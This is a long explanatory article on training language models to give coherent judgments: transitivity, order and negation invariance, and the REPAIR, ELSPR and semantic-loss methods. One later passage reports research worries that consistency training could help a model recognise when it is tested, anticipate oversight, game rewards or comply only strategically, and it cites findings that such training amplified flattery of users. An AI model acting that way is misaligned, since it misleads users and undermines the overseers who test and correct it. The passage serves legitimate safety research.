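# Training Language Models to Give Coherent Judgments: Transitivity, Negation and Probability

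## What coherent judgments are and how training can ask for them

Large language models are programs trained on a lot of text, first to predict the next word and then to answer questions and follow instructions. People now also use them to judge which of two summaries is better, whether a claim is true, or how likely an event is. Researchers call a model that compares or grades the outputs of other models a judge model.

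A set of judgments is coherent when a single ranking, or a single set of beliefs, could have produced all of it. Language models often give incoherent judgments, and researchers have tried to fix this by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. Some remove contradictions from the training data, some add a penalty for contradictions, and some reward only accurate answers and then check how coherence changes. Any of these methods can make a model contradict itself less. It is much less clear whether the model then answers from one underlying ranking or set of beliefs, or has only become more consistent on the kinds of question used in training.

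### Four rules and how models break them

A pairwise preference is a model's verdict on which of two items is better, or ranks higher on some stated quality. Transitivity requires that a model which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If it picks summary A over B, B over C and then C over A, its verdicts form a cycle. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measures transitivity by picking groups of items at random and counting the share of groups in which the model's verdicts contain no cycle. On groups of five summaries, GPT-3.5, an outdated OpenAI model, scored 82.5%, so about one group in six contained a cycle. That is poor for a judge but far better than the score of about 12% expected from coin flips. Five items make ten pairs and 1,024 possible patterns of verdicts, of which only 120 contain no cycle.

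Newer models' preferences are more often transitive. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the task they chose. Three random options were less likely to form a cycle in models with greater general capability.

Counting cycles treats a 51% preference the same as a 99% one. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) therefore adds a graded measure, which compares how often A beats C with how often it should, given the results of A against B and B against C. One standard way to calculate such an expected rate is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a score and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference in scores. Under this model the odds multiply, so if A beats B three times in four and B beats C three times in four, A should beat C nine times in ten.

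Order invariance requires a judge to give the same verdict when the two items swap places in the prompt. A judge that always picks the second item violates it. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested four judge models on pairs of closely matched summaries, presenting each pair in both orders and forcing a choice. The judges contradicted themselves by picking the same position both times on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. When the verdicts in a triple stayed the same after the swap, they rarely formed a cycle (at most 1.7% of triples), which hints that the judges can rank summaries decently when position bias doesn't decide the verdict. But in the worst settings only 117 to 161 of 800 triples met that condition, and these were presumably the easy ones.

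Stronger models still have this fault, sometimes even when they have the knowledge to choose correctly. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between an original research design and a version with a planted flaw, showing each pair in both orders. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one order, its written reasons for the correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time.

Negation invariance requires a model to give opposite answers to a question and its reverse. A model violates it if it names the same city when asked which of two cities is larger and which is smaller. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten frontier models whether they approved of a course of action in a moral dilemma and, separately, whether they opposed it. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned toward "no" on both questions by 0.91 on a scale with a maximum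 of 1. Huang attributes 0.70 of this to the word "no" and 0.21 to its position.

Measuring this requires attention to what each label means. An early version of *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for judge models, mixed questions in which "yes" meant that a response was accurate with questions in which "yes" meant that it contained errors. It counted a judge that answered both correctly as disagreeing with itself.

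For probabilities, the simplest rule is that P(A) and P(not-A) sum to one. A forecaster who gives 70% to rain and 60% to no rain breaks this rule. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, on 480 pairs of questions of the form "is the label X?" and "is the label not X?". When Li and colleagues read the probabilities off the model's first output token (the first word or fragment of the answer), the model answered "no" to both questions in 196 pairs, and the sum of the two probabilities was off from one by 0.293 on average. When they asked the model to write down its probabilities, the average error fell to 0.122, and the errors tended toward "yes" to both questions instead. The incoherence therefore depends partly on how one extracts the answer. It also depends on the model. Li and colleagues cite a comparison in which GPT-5 passes this check almost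 perfectly.

The sum rule follows from a broader requirement called probabilistic coherence. A set of stated probabilities is coherent if at least one probability distribution could produce all of them. Someone who bets according to incoherent probabilities can be led to accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

A good score on one rule does not reliably predict good scores on the others. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the older model Mistral-7B had one of the best transitivity scores on summaries, 95.1%, but it kept the same judgment only 59.9% of the time when the order of the options was swapped, and correctly reversed its judgment only 51.2% of the time when the question was negated.

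### Why ordinary fine-tuning lets contradictions stand

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a question *x* with a desired answer *y* and raises the probability *p*(*y* | *x*). Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answer, scores that answer with a reward, and raises the expected reward. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that developers should train models for self-consistency, point out that both objectives are sums of terms that each contain one question and one answer. No term can therefore measure whether two answers conflict.

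Suppose two models each answer four questions: whether P is true, whether not-P is true, and the same two questions about an unrelated statement Q. The first model gets both P questions right and both Q questions wrong, so its answers are coherent. The second gets one question in each pair right, so it contradicts itself about both P and Q. Each model has two right answers out of four, and if they are equally confident, their loss is identical, so ordinary training doesn't favor the coherent model.

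A model that answered everything correctly would also be consistent. Pres and colleagues grant that consistency may emerge from ordinary training at scale, given enough coverage in the data. They think coverage is the problem, because developers have nearly used up the text they can easily get and models are still inconsistent. Recent evidence is split. Wang and colleagues found a falling rate of cycles, which supports the view that coherence improves with capability, but Huang found at least one bias in every configuration tested, and the newest models were not the least biased.

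### An objective that scores answers together

As a remedy, Pres and colleagues propose a consistency function, φ, which takes several questions and the model's answers and returns one score. In the basic version, φ is 0 if the answers stand in the required relation and −1 if they don't. For negation, φ checks that the model gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. For order invariance, it checks that the same comparison has the same winner in both orders, and for transitivity, it checks that three comparisons don't form a cycle. None of these checks requires knowing the right answer.

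There are three main ways to put φ to work. The most common in spirit is a weighted penalty, where training maximizes

L(θ) + λ · E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)]

θ is the model's parameters, L is the ordinary objective (where higher is better), E is the average over answers the model might give, and λ sets how much weight consistency gets relative to L. Reinforcement learning can optimize this directly, using φ as a reward for the whole group of answers.

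Training with a hard constraint maximizes L only among models that satisfy φ. Gradient-based training can't easily enforce this, so in practice developers apply the constraint when the model answers, by discarding outputs that violate it.

The remaining option uses φ to select training data. It searches for the consistent set of answers closest to the model's current answers and trains the model toward that set. The usual shortcut is to sample groups of answers from the model, discard the inconsistent groups, and fine-tune on the rest.

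The effect of φ depends on whether it compares sampled answers or stated probabilities. Suppose a model, asked repeatedly, says "yes" to a statement 70% of the time and "yes" to its negation 30% of the time. As probabilities, these are coherent. But if φ compares single sampled answers, the two answers will contradict each other by matching 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 for two yeses, plus 0.3 × 0.7 for two noes). That rate falls to zero only if the model always answers "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. A penalty on sampled answers therefore pushes the model toward certainty, while a penalty on stated probabilities can leave its uncertainty unchanged.

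Pres and colleagues leave the choice of φ open. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) takes the constraints from theorems in decision theory and describes the resulting penalties as instances of Pres and colleagues' program. In each theorem, a set of answers satisfies certain axioms if and only if some probability distribution, utility function or both could have produced it. A penalty built from one of these theorems is zero exactly when such an explanation of the answers exists.

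### The alphabetical judge

Consistency alone is still not worth having, because a judge can be consistent without knowing anything about what it judges. One example is a judge that always prefers the essay whose title comes first alphabetically. Its verdicts are transitive because the alphabet is an ordering. They are order-invariant because they don't depend on where each essay appears in the prompt. They are also negation-invariant because, when asked which essay is worse, the judge names the one with the later title. This judge therefore gets a perfect score of zero on every φ described above.

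Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, also acknowledge that their diagnostics, which count cycles of three, cannot detect a judge that is biased in a perfectly consistent way. They describe another judge that draws a random ranking at the start of each run and sticks to it. Every run is free of cycles, but different runs can produce different rankings.

Real judges aren't this bad, and their consistency is some evidence of accuracy. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges with the reference answers of JudgeBench, a benchmark for judge models. When a judge's verdict stayed the same after the two responses were swapped, its original verdict matched the reference on 60–69% of pairs. When the verdict flipped, the match rate was only 47–51%, so flipping is a sign of guessing. But at least three in ten of the stable verdicts were wrong, and a consistency penalty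 does not penalize those errors.

The objective therefore needs the term L in the formula to rule out solutions like the alphabetical judge. L can be a loss on labeled examples, which penalizes that judge for getting the labels wrong. It can also be an anchor, a penalty for drifting away from the original model's answers, which is large for the alphabetical judge because its answers are so different from the original model's.

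I would not treat the two as interchangeable.

 

Labels add outside information, which an anchor can't do because it only preserves what the model already had. Suppose a model calls a statement true with 95% confidence and also calls its negation true with 60% confidence. The smallest change that removes the contradiction is to flip the answer about the negation. This is an improvement if the statement is true, but if it is false, training has spread a confident error to a second question. Training for consistency can also reinforce bad conduct. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found that it tended to amplify flattery of users even as it suppressed some other faults. Andrews also says plainly that "coherence is not enough" and that the penalties are not a standalone objective.

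### One ranking or many repairs

Suppose training has worked, including the training on labels, and the model no longer contradicts itself on the training questions. This could have happened in two quite different ways.

One hypothesis is that the model now has an underlying ranking, a single ordering of all the items that determines every pairwise verdict (or, for statements, a single set of beliefs). The other is that it has learned repairs to particular templates, the fixed logical patterns of related questions used in training. For example, given "is X better than Y?", a model could put the two items into some standard order, judge them once, and derive the answers to the swapped and negated questions from that verdict. It would then be order-invariant and negation-invariant on every pair, but without an underlying ranking it could still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

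Both kinds of model can reach zero loss on the same training questions, because the loss depends only on the questions sampled. The theorems that Andrews uses guarantee that some distribution or utility function could explain the answers collected from a model with zero penalty, but they don't cover its answers to other questions. A model could also fall between the two kinds, for example by switching among several orderings that are each coherent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes such switching as an explanation of cycles.

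Telling the hypotheses apart requires testing for transfer, meaning improvement on things left out of training. There are five kinds of test for this, and some are stronger than others.

- Held-out items put new items into the trained question forms. This catches a model that has memorized its verdicts. It does not catch the template repair just described, which works on any items whatever.
- Held-out pairs use items that both appeared in training, but never against each other. An underlying ranking settles these verdicts in advance. The test is most telling when training has moved something: if it lifts D above B, and B already stood above A, then D should now beat A as well, though nobody trained that comparison.
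- Held-out logical patterns train on one relation, say negation, and test on another, such as transitivity or statements joined by "and" or "or".
- New wordings ask the same thing in words, or with answer labels, that training did not use.
- Longer cycles check chains of four or more items after training on three.

For all five, the score that counts is the change from before training, because a model may already have been coherent enough to pass a held-out test.

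Results on untrained patterns can differ from results on trained ones even when the underlying fault is the same. Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation missed a sum of one by only 0.064. When they asked separately about three labels of which exactly one applied, the probabilities summed to 1.14 on average and exceeded one on 159 of the 160 items. They trace both errors to a slightly too high probability for each label, which counts once in a negation pair and three times in a set of three labels, so a test on negation alone would have made the problem look small.

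New wordings of a question should include reversed questions and different answer labels as well as synonyms. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) separates rewording a question ("which city is larger?" asked in three ways) from reversing it ("which city is smaller?"), and combines six templates with two orders to get twelve prompts for each pair of cities. A model with one ranking of cities by size would give the same ranking on all twelve. Andrews likewise wants contradictions between paraphrases to count as violations. Changing the answer labels can matter just as much. In Huang's tests, GPT-5.6-Luna with no reasoning showed almost no bias on the ordinary yes/no versions of "approve" and "oppose". When the answers became A and B, with their meanings and positions balanced, it leaned toward the affirmative verdict by 0.42, a bias that the yes/no form alone would have missed.

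Checking for cycles of more than three items helps only when some comparisons are missing. Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, but has not compared A with C or B with D. Liu and colleagues use a four-item cycle of this kind to point out that a check on groups of three finds nothing wrong, because no three of the items have all been compared with each other. If the model is then asked about A and C and prefers A, then A, C and D form a cycle. If it prefers C, then A, B and C do. Once every pair has been compared, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Checking longer cycles is therefore useful when training data is sparse, and nearly redundant when training and testing cover every pair.

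### What Pres and colleagues hope for, and the objections

Pres and colleagues hope that training on some consistency relations will lead models to respect consistency relations in general. They draw an analogy to fine-tuning on instructions, which taught models to follow instructions in general, including in formats absent from the training data, but they present this transfer only as a possibility. It would require more than learning an underlying ranking of one set of items, since the model would have to be coherent on relations it had never practiced.

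Training Language Models to Give Coherent Judgments addresses several objections, including that the approach only replaces the difficulty of specifying good answers with that of specifying φ and collecting related questions. The paper replies that checking whether two answers agree is easier than producing consistent answers, and that language models can do the checking. That seems right for a statement and its negation, but it is less reassuring for looser relations, where the checker is itself a judge model and may have the faults that training is supposed to remove.

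Another objection is that a model can become consistent without giving useful judgments, as the alphabetical judge does. In practice, a model is more likely to become so cautious that it never says anything definite enough to contradict. The proposed remedy is to train for consistency jointly with rewards for helpful and specific answers, or to add consistency training afterwards while limiting the drift from the original model.

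A model trained too hard for consistency could also become rigid, even though some answers should change with context. Andrews encounters a version of this problem and recommends testing coherence within one assigned role at a time, because it isn't clear that a model playing two different forecasters should give the same probabilities for both. Pres and colleagues call the trade-off between consistency and flexibility an open empirical question, though they would accept some loss of accuracy for a model that could consistently explain its own behavior.

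Their Appendix B discusses safety. If φ comes from human feedback, training inherits the known failures of human feedback, including models that game the reward or comply only strategically, and persuasive explanations may make these failures worse. The deeper worry is about agency. A model under pressure to be consistent across many contexts and long stretches of time may learn to represent what it is and how it tends to act, because this is an efficient way to stay consistent. Such a self-model could help it recognize when it is being tested, anticipate oversight and pursue bad aims more effectively. They don't find this worry decisive, because they expect consistent models that describe themselves accurately to be easier to oversee. They still want tests for deception and situational awareness to continue.

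Both the worry and the reassurance assume that training changes more than the model's answers. If a model had only learned to fix inconsistencies in familiar question templates, it would have developed little new self-model to worry about, and an overseer could infer little from its consistency on the trained questions about how it would act on others.

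## Training on preference data with the cycles removed

The simplest way to train for coherence is to change the training examples and keep the objective the same. People who compare summaries or search results contradict one another, and a model that learns from their judgments may learn the contradictions too. Liu and colleagues note that annotators usually agree on only 60% to 80% of such comparisons, and they suspect that contradictory labels are one source of incoherence in trained models. Their method, REPAIR, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, turns the labels into a ranking before training starts.

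### How REPAIR rewrites the comparisons

REPAIR begins with annotators' pairwise preferences among items of the same kind, such as several summaries of one text. For each item it computes a win-loss rate:

(wins − losses) / comparisons

It sorts the items by this rate and generates every comparison that the ranking implies, skipping pairs with equal rates. An optional last step adds a negated copy of each comparison, where the task is to pick the worse item and the answer is reversed.

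Suppose annotators prefer summary A to B, B to C, C to A, and A to D. The verdicts on A, B and C form a cycle. A has two wins and one loss, so its rate is 1/3. B and C each have one win and one loss, so their rates are 0. D lost its only comparison, so its rate is −1. The ranking is therefore A, then B and C level, then D. The new training set contains five comparisons: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over D and C over D. REPAIR reversed one of the annotators' verdicts (C over A), dropped another (B over C), and added two comparisons that the annotators did not make (B over D and C over D).

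The win-loss rate ignores how strong an item's opponents were. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, then B and C both have a rate of 0, and REPAIR discards the verdict on B and C although nothing contradicts it. An item that won its only comparison gets the best possible rate, ahead of an item that won five out of six. Liu and colleagues also tried two methods that account for opponents' strength, the Elo ratings used in chess and the Bradley-Terry model. The resulting judges had transitivity scores of 97.7% and 98.6%, compared with 97.5% with win-loss rates, so the choice of ranking method made little difference.

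### How the scores work

Liu and colleagues score the trained models on transitivity, again in groups of five items, on order invariance (which they call commutativity) and on negation invariance. Coin flips score 50% on order invariance and negation invariance. For transitivity, the chance level depends on the size of the group. K items make K(K−1)/2 pairs with two possible verdicts each, so there are 2^(K(K−1)/2) patterns of verdicts, and K! of them are rankings. For three items that is 6 patterns out of 8, or 75%, compared with the 12% already given for five. (The paper prints the number of patterns as 2^K. This must be a misprint, because for five items it would give 32 patterns, fewer than the 120 rankings.)

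The same behavior gets a lower transitivity score on groups of five items than on groups of three. A group of five contains ten triples, and if the verdicts on the group include a cycle, between one and five of those triples are cyclic. A score of 95.4% on groups of five therefore means that between 0.5% and 2.3% of all triples are cyclic, compared with 25% for coin flips.

The order of presentation can distort the transitivity score. The algorithm in the paper's appendix presents each pair once, with the lower-numbered item first. A judge that always picks the first option would therefore rank the items by number and score 100%, whatever their content. Another appendix describes running every pair in both orders, but it doesn't explain how conflicting verdicts enter the transitivity score. This distortion might be why Mistral-7B had a very high transitivity score but poor order invariance.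 A high transitivity score is much more meaningful when order invariance is also high.

### What the training changed

For the main experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, older open-weight model from Meta, on people's comparisons of summaries. In the original comparisons, 98.4% of groups of five had no cycles, so the researchers flipped 10% of the labels at random, which lowered this figure to 87.6%. They trained one copy of the model on the noisy data, another on the output of REPAIR, and a third on that output plus the negated comparisons. They tested every version on 200 cases left out of training.

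| Training data | Number of comparisons | Agreement with human labels | Transitivity (groups of five) | Order invariance | Negation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | – | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Noisy data, 10% of labels flipped | 14,800 | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| REPAIR data | 30,900 | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| REPAIR data with negations | 61,800 | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

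Training on the noisy data accounts for most of the improvement between the untrained model and the REPAIR model, including 10.8 of the 14.3 points gained in transitivity and 18.2 of the 21.0 points in order invariance. This data made the model more consistent despite its contradictions because the labels were flipped at random. Nothing in the summaries predicts the flips, so the pattern left to learn is the one in the other 90% of labels. A model that has learned to compare summaries also gives fewer verdicts that depend on chance or the order of the summaries.

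Judges trained by other developers show a similar pattern. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, compared six judge models with the general-purpose models they were fine-tuned from. The fine-tuning was ordinary training for judging, with no step for removing cycles. For each question, Feng and colleagues counted the fewest verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. On answers of similar quality, this number was 17% to 34% lower for five of the judges than for the original models, and 2% higher for the sixth.

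In the main experiment, REPAIR itself added 3.5 points of transitivity and 2.8 points of order invariance, but it did not improve agreement with human labels. The REPAIR set also had about twice as many comparisons as the noisy set. To control for this, an appendix reports training on a random sample of the REPAIR comparisons, equal in size to the noisy set. In those runs, transitivity was 92.4% with the noisy data, 96.3% with the equal-sized sample and 97.5% with the full REPAIR set. About three quarters of the gain therefore remains at equal size, so cleaner labels seem to matter more than extra ones. However, agreement with human labels was lower with the equal-sized sample (69.1%) than with the noisy data (71.3%).

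The same appendix gives an idea of how much these scores vary between runs. Training on noisy data led to an order invariance of 88.4% in the main experiment and 79.6% in the appendix. Since two versions of the same baseline differ by almost nine points, REPAIR's 2.8-point gain in order invariance in the main experiment is weak evidence by itself. The transitivity gain is better supported, because it appears in every comparison the paper reports and ranges from 3.5 to 6.2 points.

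One of those comparisons uses a second dataset, taken from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries. Each query came with ten passages, which GPT-3.5 had ranked to provide the labels. Transitivity was 74.2% before training, 86.7% after training on noisy data and 91.3% with REPAIR. Liu and colleagues then used the models inside a sorting algorithm that needs fewer comparisons because it assumes judgments are transitive. The correlation between the sorted list and the reference ranking was 0.19 for the untrained model, 0.58 after noisy training and 0.61 after REPAIR, so training on noisy data again accounted for most of the gain.

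A bigger limitation is that the researchers didn't train a model on the original labels, before the flips. The results show that REPAIR can undo random errors they added to the data, but not that it improves on real annotations. Random flips are also the easiest kind of error for a win count to correct, because they tend to cancel out. If annotators all favor longer summaries, their verdicts can be transitive and still wrong, and REPAIR would copy the bias into thousands of new comparisons.

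### Negation needed its own training data

Negation invariance changed differently from the other scores. It fell slightly when the model trained on noisy data, stayed near that level with REPAIR, and rose to 87.9% only when the training data contained negated questions. In the equal-size runs, it was 64.0% before training, 60.9% with noisy data, 61.7% with REPAIR and 84.5% with negations. The corresponding figures on MS MARCO were 64.7%, 62.9%, 63.1% and 85.5%.

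This tests whether training transfers to a logical pattern left out of the training data, and the model failed all three times. After REPAIR training, the model picked the same summary as better in both orders about nine times in ten. If it had used the same ranking to answer "which is worse?", it should have named the other summary about as reliably. It did so only six times in ten, when chance would give five. The model also hadn't learned to ignore the word "worse" and name the better summary anyway, because that would have pushed the score toward zero.

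The model may have no underlying ranking of the summaries, only a better procedure for answering the trained question, or it may have a ranking that it doesn't use when answering the reversed question. The results are consistent with both explanations. In either case, the repair was specific to a type of question, though the gains in transitivity and order invariance carried over to new summaries.

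The negated examples seem to have done little harm. Transitivity fell by 0.2 points and order invariance by 0.7, which on 200 test cases is too little to need an explanation. Liu and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the negated examples distracted the model or made it forget. Other researchers have written the negation rule into the loss itself, as the next section describes.

### ELSPR deletes the verdicts that cause cycles

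In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked with contradictions that a judge model had produced by itself, whereas REPAIR's were mostly artificial. The judge, Alibaba's large model Qwen2.5-Max, compared answers that 14 language models had given to open-ended questions from the AlpacaEval benchmark, with each pair presented in both orders. They planned to train a much smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to imitate these verdicts.

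ELSPR cleans the verdicts on each question in four steps:

1. It treats the answers as points and draws an arrow from the loser of each comparison to the winner. If the two orders of presentation gave different winners, it draws arrows both ways and counts the pair as a tie.
2. It finds groups of answers in which one can travel along the arrows from any answer to any other. (Graph theorists call such a group a strongly connected component.) Three answers in a cycle form a group of this kind.
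3. Within each group, it counts every answer's wins and reorders the answers by that number. Answers with equally many wins become ties.
4. It deletes every training example that disagrees with the new order. This includes all examples for pairs that are now tied, because the judge always had to name a winner.

For example, suppose a judge ranks seven answers in a clear order from 1 to 7, except that it prefers answer 7 to answer 1. That verdict connects the bottom of the ranking to the top, so all seven answers form one group. Answers 1 and 2 have five wins each, and answers 6 and 7 have one each. ELSPR deletes the verdict between 7 and 1, but it also deletes the verdict between 1 and 2 and the verdict between 6 and 7, which both fit the order. It keeps the other 18 of the 21 pairs.

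Across the whole dataset, this procedure removed about 20% of the examples. Unlike REPAIR, it never adds a comparison or reverses a label.

Yu and colleagues measure non-transitivity as the share of answers that belong to groups of three or more, leaving out groups in which every pair is tied. They tested the trained judges on answers from seven models that had not contributed to the training data. The share was 81.51% for the small judge before training, 64.28% after training on all the verdicts, and 50.50% after training on the filtered ones. Ordinary imitation again accounted for much of the drop, 17 of the 31 points, but filtering contributed the other 14, much more than REPAIR had.

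Filtering lowered average non-transitivity from 59.9% to 46.7% in the matching tests. Deleting 20% of the examples at random left it almost unchanged at 60.1%, so the gain did not come simply from using less data. Filtering also helped another base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, lowering its average from 60.6% to 48.1%.

AlpacaEval consists of five question sets, and Yu and colleagues trained a separate judge on each and tested it on all five. Filtering lowered non-transitivity by an average of 13.2 points on the question set used for training and 13.9 points on the other four. The benefit therefore carried over in full to new questions with new answers, which is good evidence against memorization. However, ELSPR tested only the form of question used in training, not the reversed questions to which REPAIR's gains did not extend.

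The benefit also depended on the prompt. When Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prompt that let the judge declare a tie, filtering lowered average non-transitivity only from 78.5% to 75.1%, and raised it on one of the five question sets.

Filtering barely changed the judge's average agreement with human verdicts, which rose from 66.5% to 67.1%. That difference could easily be noise on about 650 questions. The correlation between the judge's ranking of models and the human one rose from 0.96 to 0.97. The small judge trained on filtered verdicts was far more consistent than Qwen2.5-Max, the large model it imitated, whose non-transitivity was 67.96%. But Qwen2.5-Max agreed with people slightly more often, at 68.9%.

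### Half of the answers still lie in cycles

Taken at face value, 50.50% means that three or four of the seven answers to a typical question still belong to a cycle. So even after training on data with the cycles removed, the judge's verdicts don't all fit one ranking. A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would do much worse, with about 96% of the answers in cycles.

However, the measure overstates the inconsistency. In the example above, one odd verdict out of 21 puts all seven answers in a cycle, for a score of 100%. Ties can also produce that score, even with no real cycle. For example, a judge might rank the answers soundly but be unable to separate neighbors, so its verdict on each neighboring pair flips with the order of presentation, while its other verdicts are stable and correct. Two-way arrows then link answer 1 to answer 2, answer 2 to answer 3 and so on, and all seven answers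 count as non-transitive.

Yu and colleagues compare this situation to a series of colors running from yellow to orange, where a person can't tell neighboring shades apart but can easily distinguish the two ends.

Recent evidence suggests that much of what researchers call non-transitivity is of this kind. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small judge models compare school reading texts and student essays. They presented each pair in both orders and counted a flipped verdict as a tie. The rate of strict cycles, which contain no ties, was 0.0% for every judge on both sets of texts. But in 3.6% to 29.3% of triples, A tied with B and B tied with C while A and C did not tie. The overall rate of non-transitive triples was strongly correlated with the rate of order flips (0.93).

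So the remaining 50.50% does not rule out an underlying ranking. It would if most of it were strict cycles, but ELSPR's measure also counts contradictions that involve ties. *TrustJudge* (2025) is more informative because it treats the two as separate faults.

The improvement is ambiguous in the same way. Whenever the order of presentation flips a verdict, ELSPR's filter has to delete at least one of the two examples, because no single ranking of the answers agrees with both. So part of what the small judge learned may have been to ignore position. A separate score for order invariance would have settled this, but the non-transitivity score can't. In the extreme case, a judge that always picks the first answer ties every pair, so ELSPR leaves out all its groups and gives it a perfect 0%.

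### Why judge models produce cycles

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* looks for the causes of non-transitivity. It used two older OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, to compare answers from three models at a time on about 800 AlpacaEval instructions. The researchers averaged the judge's preference over both orders of each pair of answers and counted averages between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties. With ties allowed, three comparisons have 27 possible outcomes, of which 14 break transitivity but only two are strict cycles.

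One cause of the cycles was that the answers were close in quality. GPT-4-Turbo broke transitivity on 4.0% of instructions when the three models it was judging were far apart in ability, and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo broke it on 21% to 23% regardless of the gap, apparently because it could hardly tell good answers from bad ones. Newer judges also do worse on close answers. Feng and colleagues found that contradictions roughly tripled when all the answers came from one model instead of six models of very different strength.

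Position bias was the other main cause. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was steadier. When it compared the three closest models, its verdicts stayed the same after the swap on 217 instructions and were intransitive on only one of them. Its verdicts were intransitive on 67 of the remaining 590 or so. Wang and colleagues also found that models with strong position bias were more likely to have intransitive preferences.

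The paper argues that position bias can't be the only cause, since some stable verdicts still broke transitivity, and it suggests that the judge's criteria may work like rock-paper-scissors. One case in 217 is thin support for this, but the mechanism is possible, and Yu and colleagues give a good example. Suppose answer A is the most rigorous, second in vividness and last in richness. B is the richest, second in rigor and last in vividness. C is the most vivid, second in richness and last in rigor. A judge that prefers whichever answer wins on two of the three criteria will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, even with no noise or position bias. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* argues that such conflicts are common, a view discussed in a later section.

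When GPT-4-Turbo explained its reasoning before giving a verdict, the number of instructions with fully stable verdicts rose from 217 to 301, but the number with verdicts that broke transitivity also rose, from 68 to 153. For all but one of those 153 instructions, swapping the order of the responses still changed at least one verdict, so reasoning did not make the stable verdicts cyclic.

Part of the increase could come from how the score treats ties. Three comparisons count as transitive if all of them are tied, but not if the judge resolves one and leaves the other two tied. Reasoning that settles only some close comparisons would create more of these mixed cases. This can't explain the whole increase, because the count also roughly doubled, from 23 to 47, with the tie band removed.

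Liu and colleagues saw a similar drop in most of the older models they tested. On summaries, the transitivity of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, fell from 94.8% to 74.0% when it reasoned before judging. They suspect that reasoning leads a model to apply a slightly different standard in each comparison. But reasoning isn't always harmful. Feng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, contradicted itself less at higher reasoning effort. Another of their results supports Liu's explanation. When judges wrote down their criteria once per question and applied them to every pair of answers, they gave 11% fewer verdicts that break the ranking.

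Cleaning the data helps with some of these causes more than others. Win counts can average out random errors and many position flips. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) relies on the same assumption when it uses cycles in a judge's verdicts to locate random errors in training feedback. Cycles caused by conflicting criteria are harder to fix. In the example of rigor, vividness and richness, each answer has one win, so ELSPR turns all three comparisons into ties and deletes them. The trained judge then has no example of how to weigh the criteria and may well produce the same cycle on the next question.

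Removing contradictions among near-equal items may help little. Brocai and Becker explain this with the Bradley-Terry model. If two items' scores differ by Δ, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts differ by |Δ|. When Δ is close to zero, the verdicts are about equally likely and we learn almost nothing about the judge from a flip, whereas a flip on a pair with a large gap is strong evidence of an error. In their tests, a judge's consistency on pairs that were far apart had a correlation of 0.90 with how well it reproduced the human ranking, compared with 0.25 for close pairs. These numbers are rough because they come from only 12 combinations of judge and text collection, but they would explain how ELSPR could cut non-transitivity by almost 14 points and gain only 0.6 points of human agreement.

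## Penalizing contradictions between a statement and its negation

REPAIR added examples to teach a model to reverse its verdict when a question is negated. Another approach is to add a penalty for contradictory answers to the training objective. One such penalty is the semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues proposed for neural networks in general in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017). Calanzone, Teso and Vergari applied it to language models in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) and called the resulting models LoCo-LMs (logically consistent language models).

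### How the semantic loss scores a contradiction

The loss needs a logical rule and a probability for each statement in it. To get the probabilities, Calanzone and colleagues ask the model separately whether A is true and whether not-A is true, and take the probability of "yes" each time. The loss treats the two answers as independent. It adds up the probabilities of all combinations of answers that satisfy the rule, and takes the negative logarithm of the total.

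For negation, two of the four combinations satisfy the rule: A is true and not-A is false, or the reverse. If the model gives A the probability p and not-A the probability q, the loss is

L = −log[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

Suppose p is 0.8 and q is 0.6. The satisfying combinations have a total probability of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44, so the loss is −ln(0.44) ≈ 0.82. The table compares this pair with four others.

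| P(A) | P(not-A) | Distance of the sum from 1 | Probability of satisfying the rule | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

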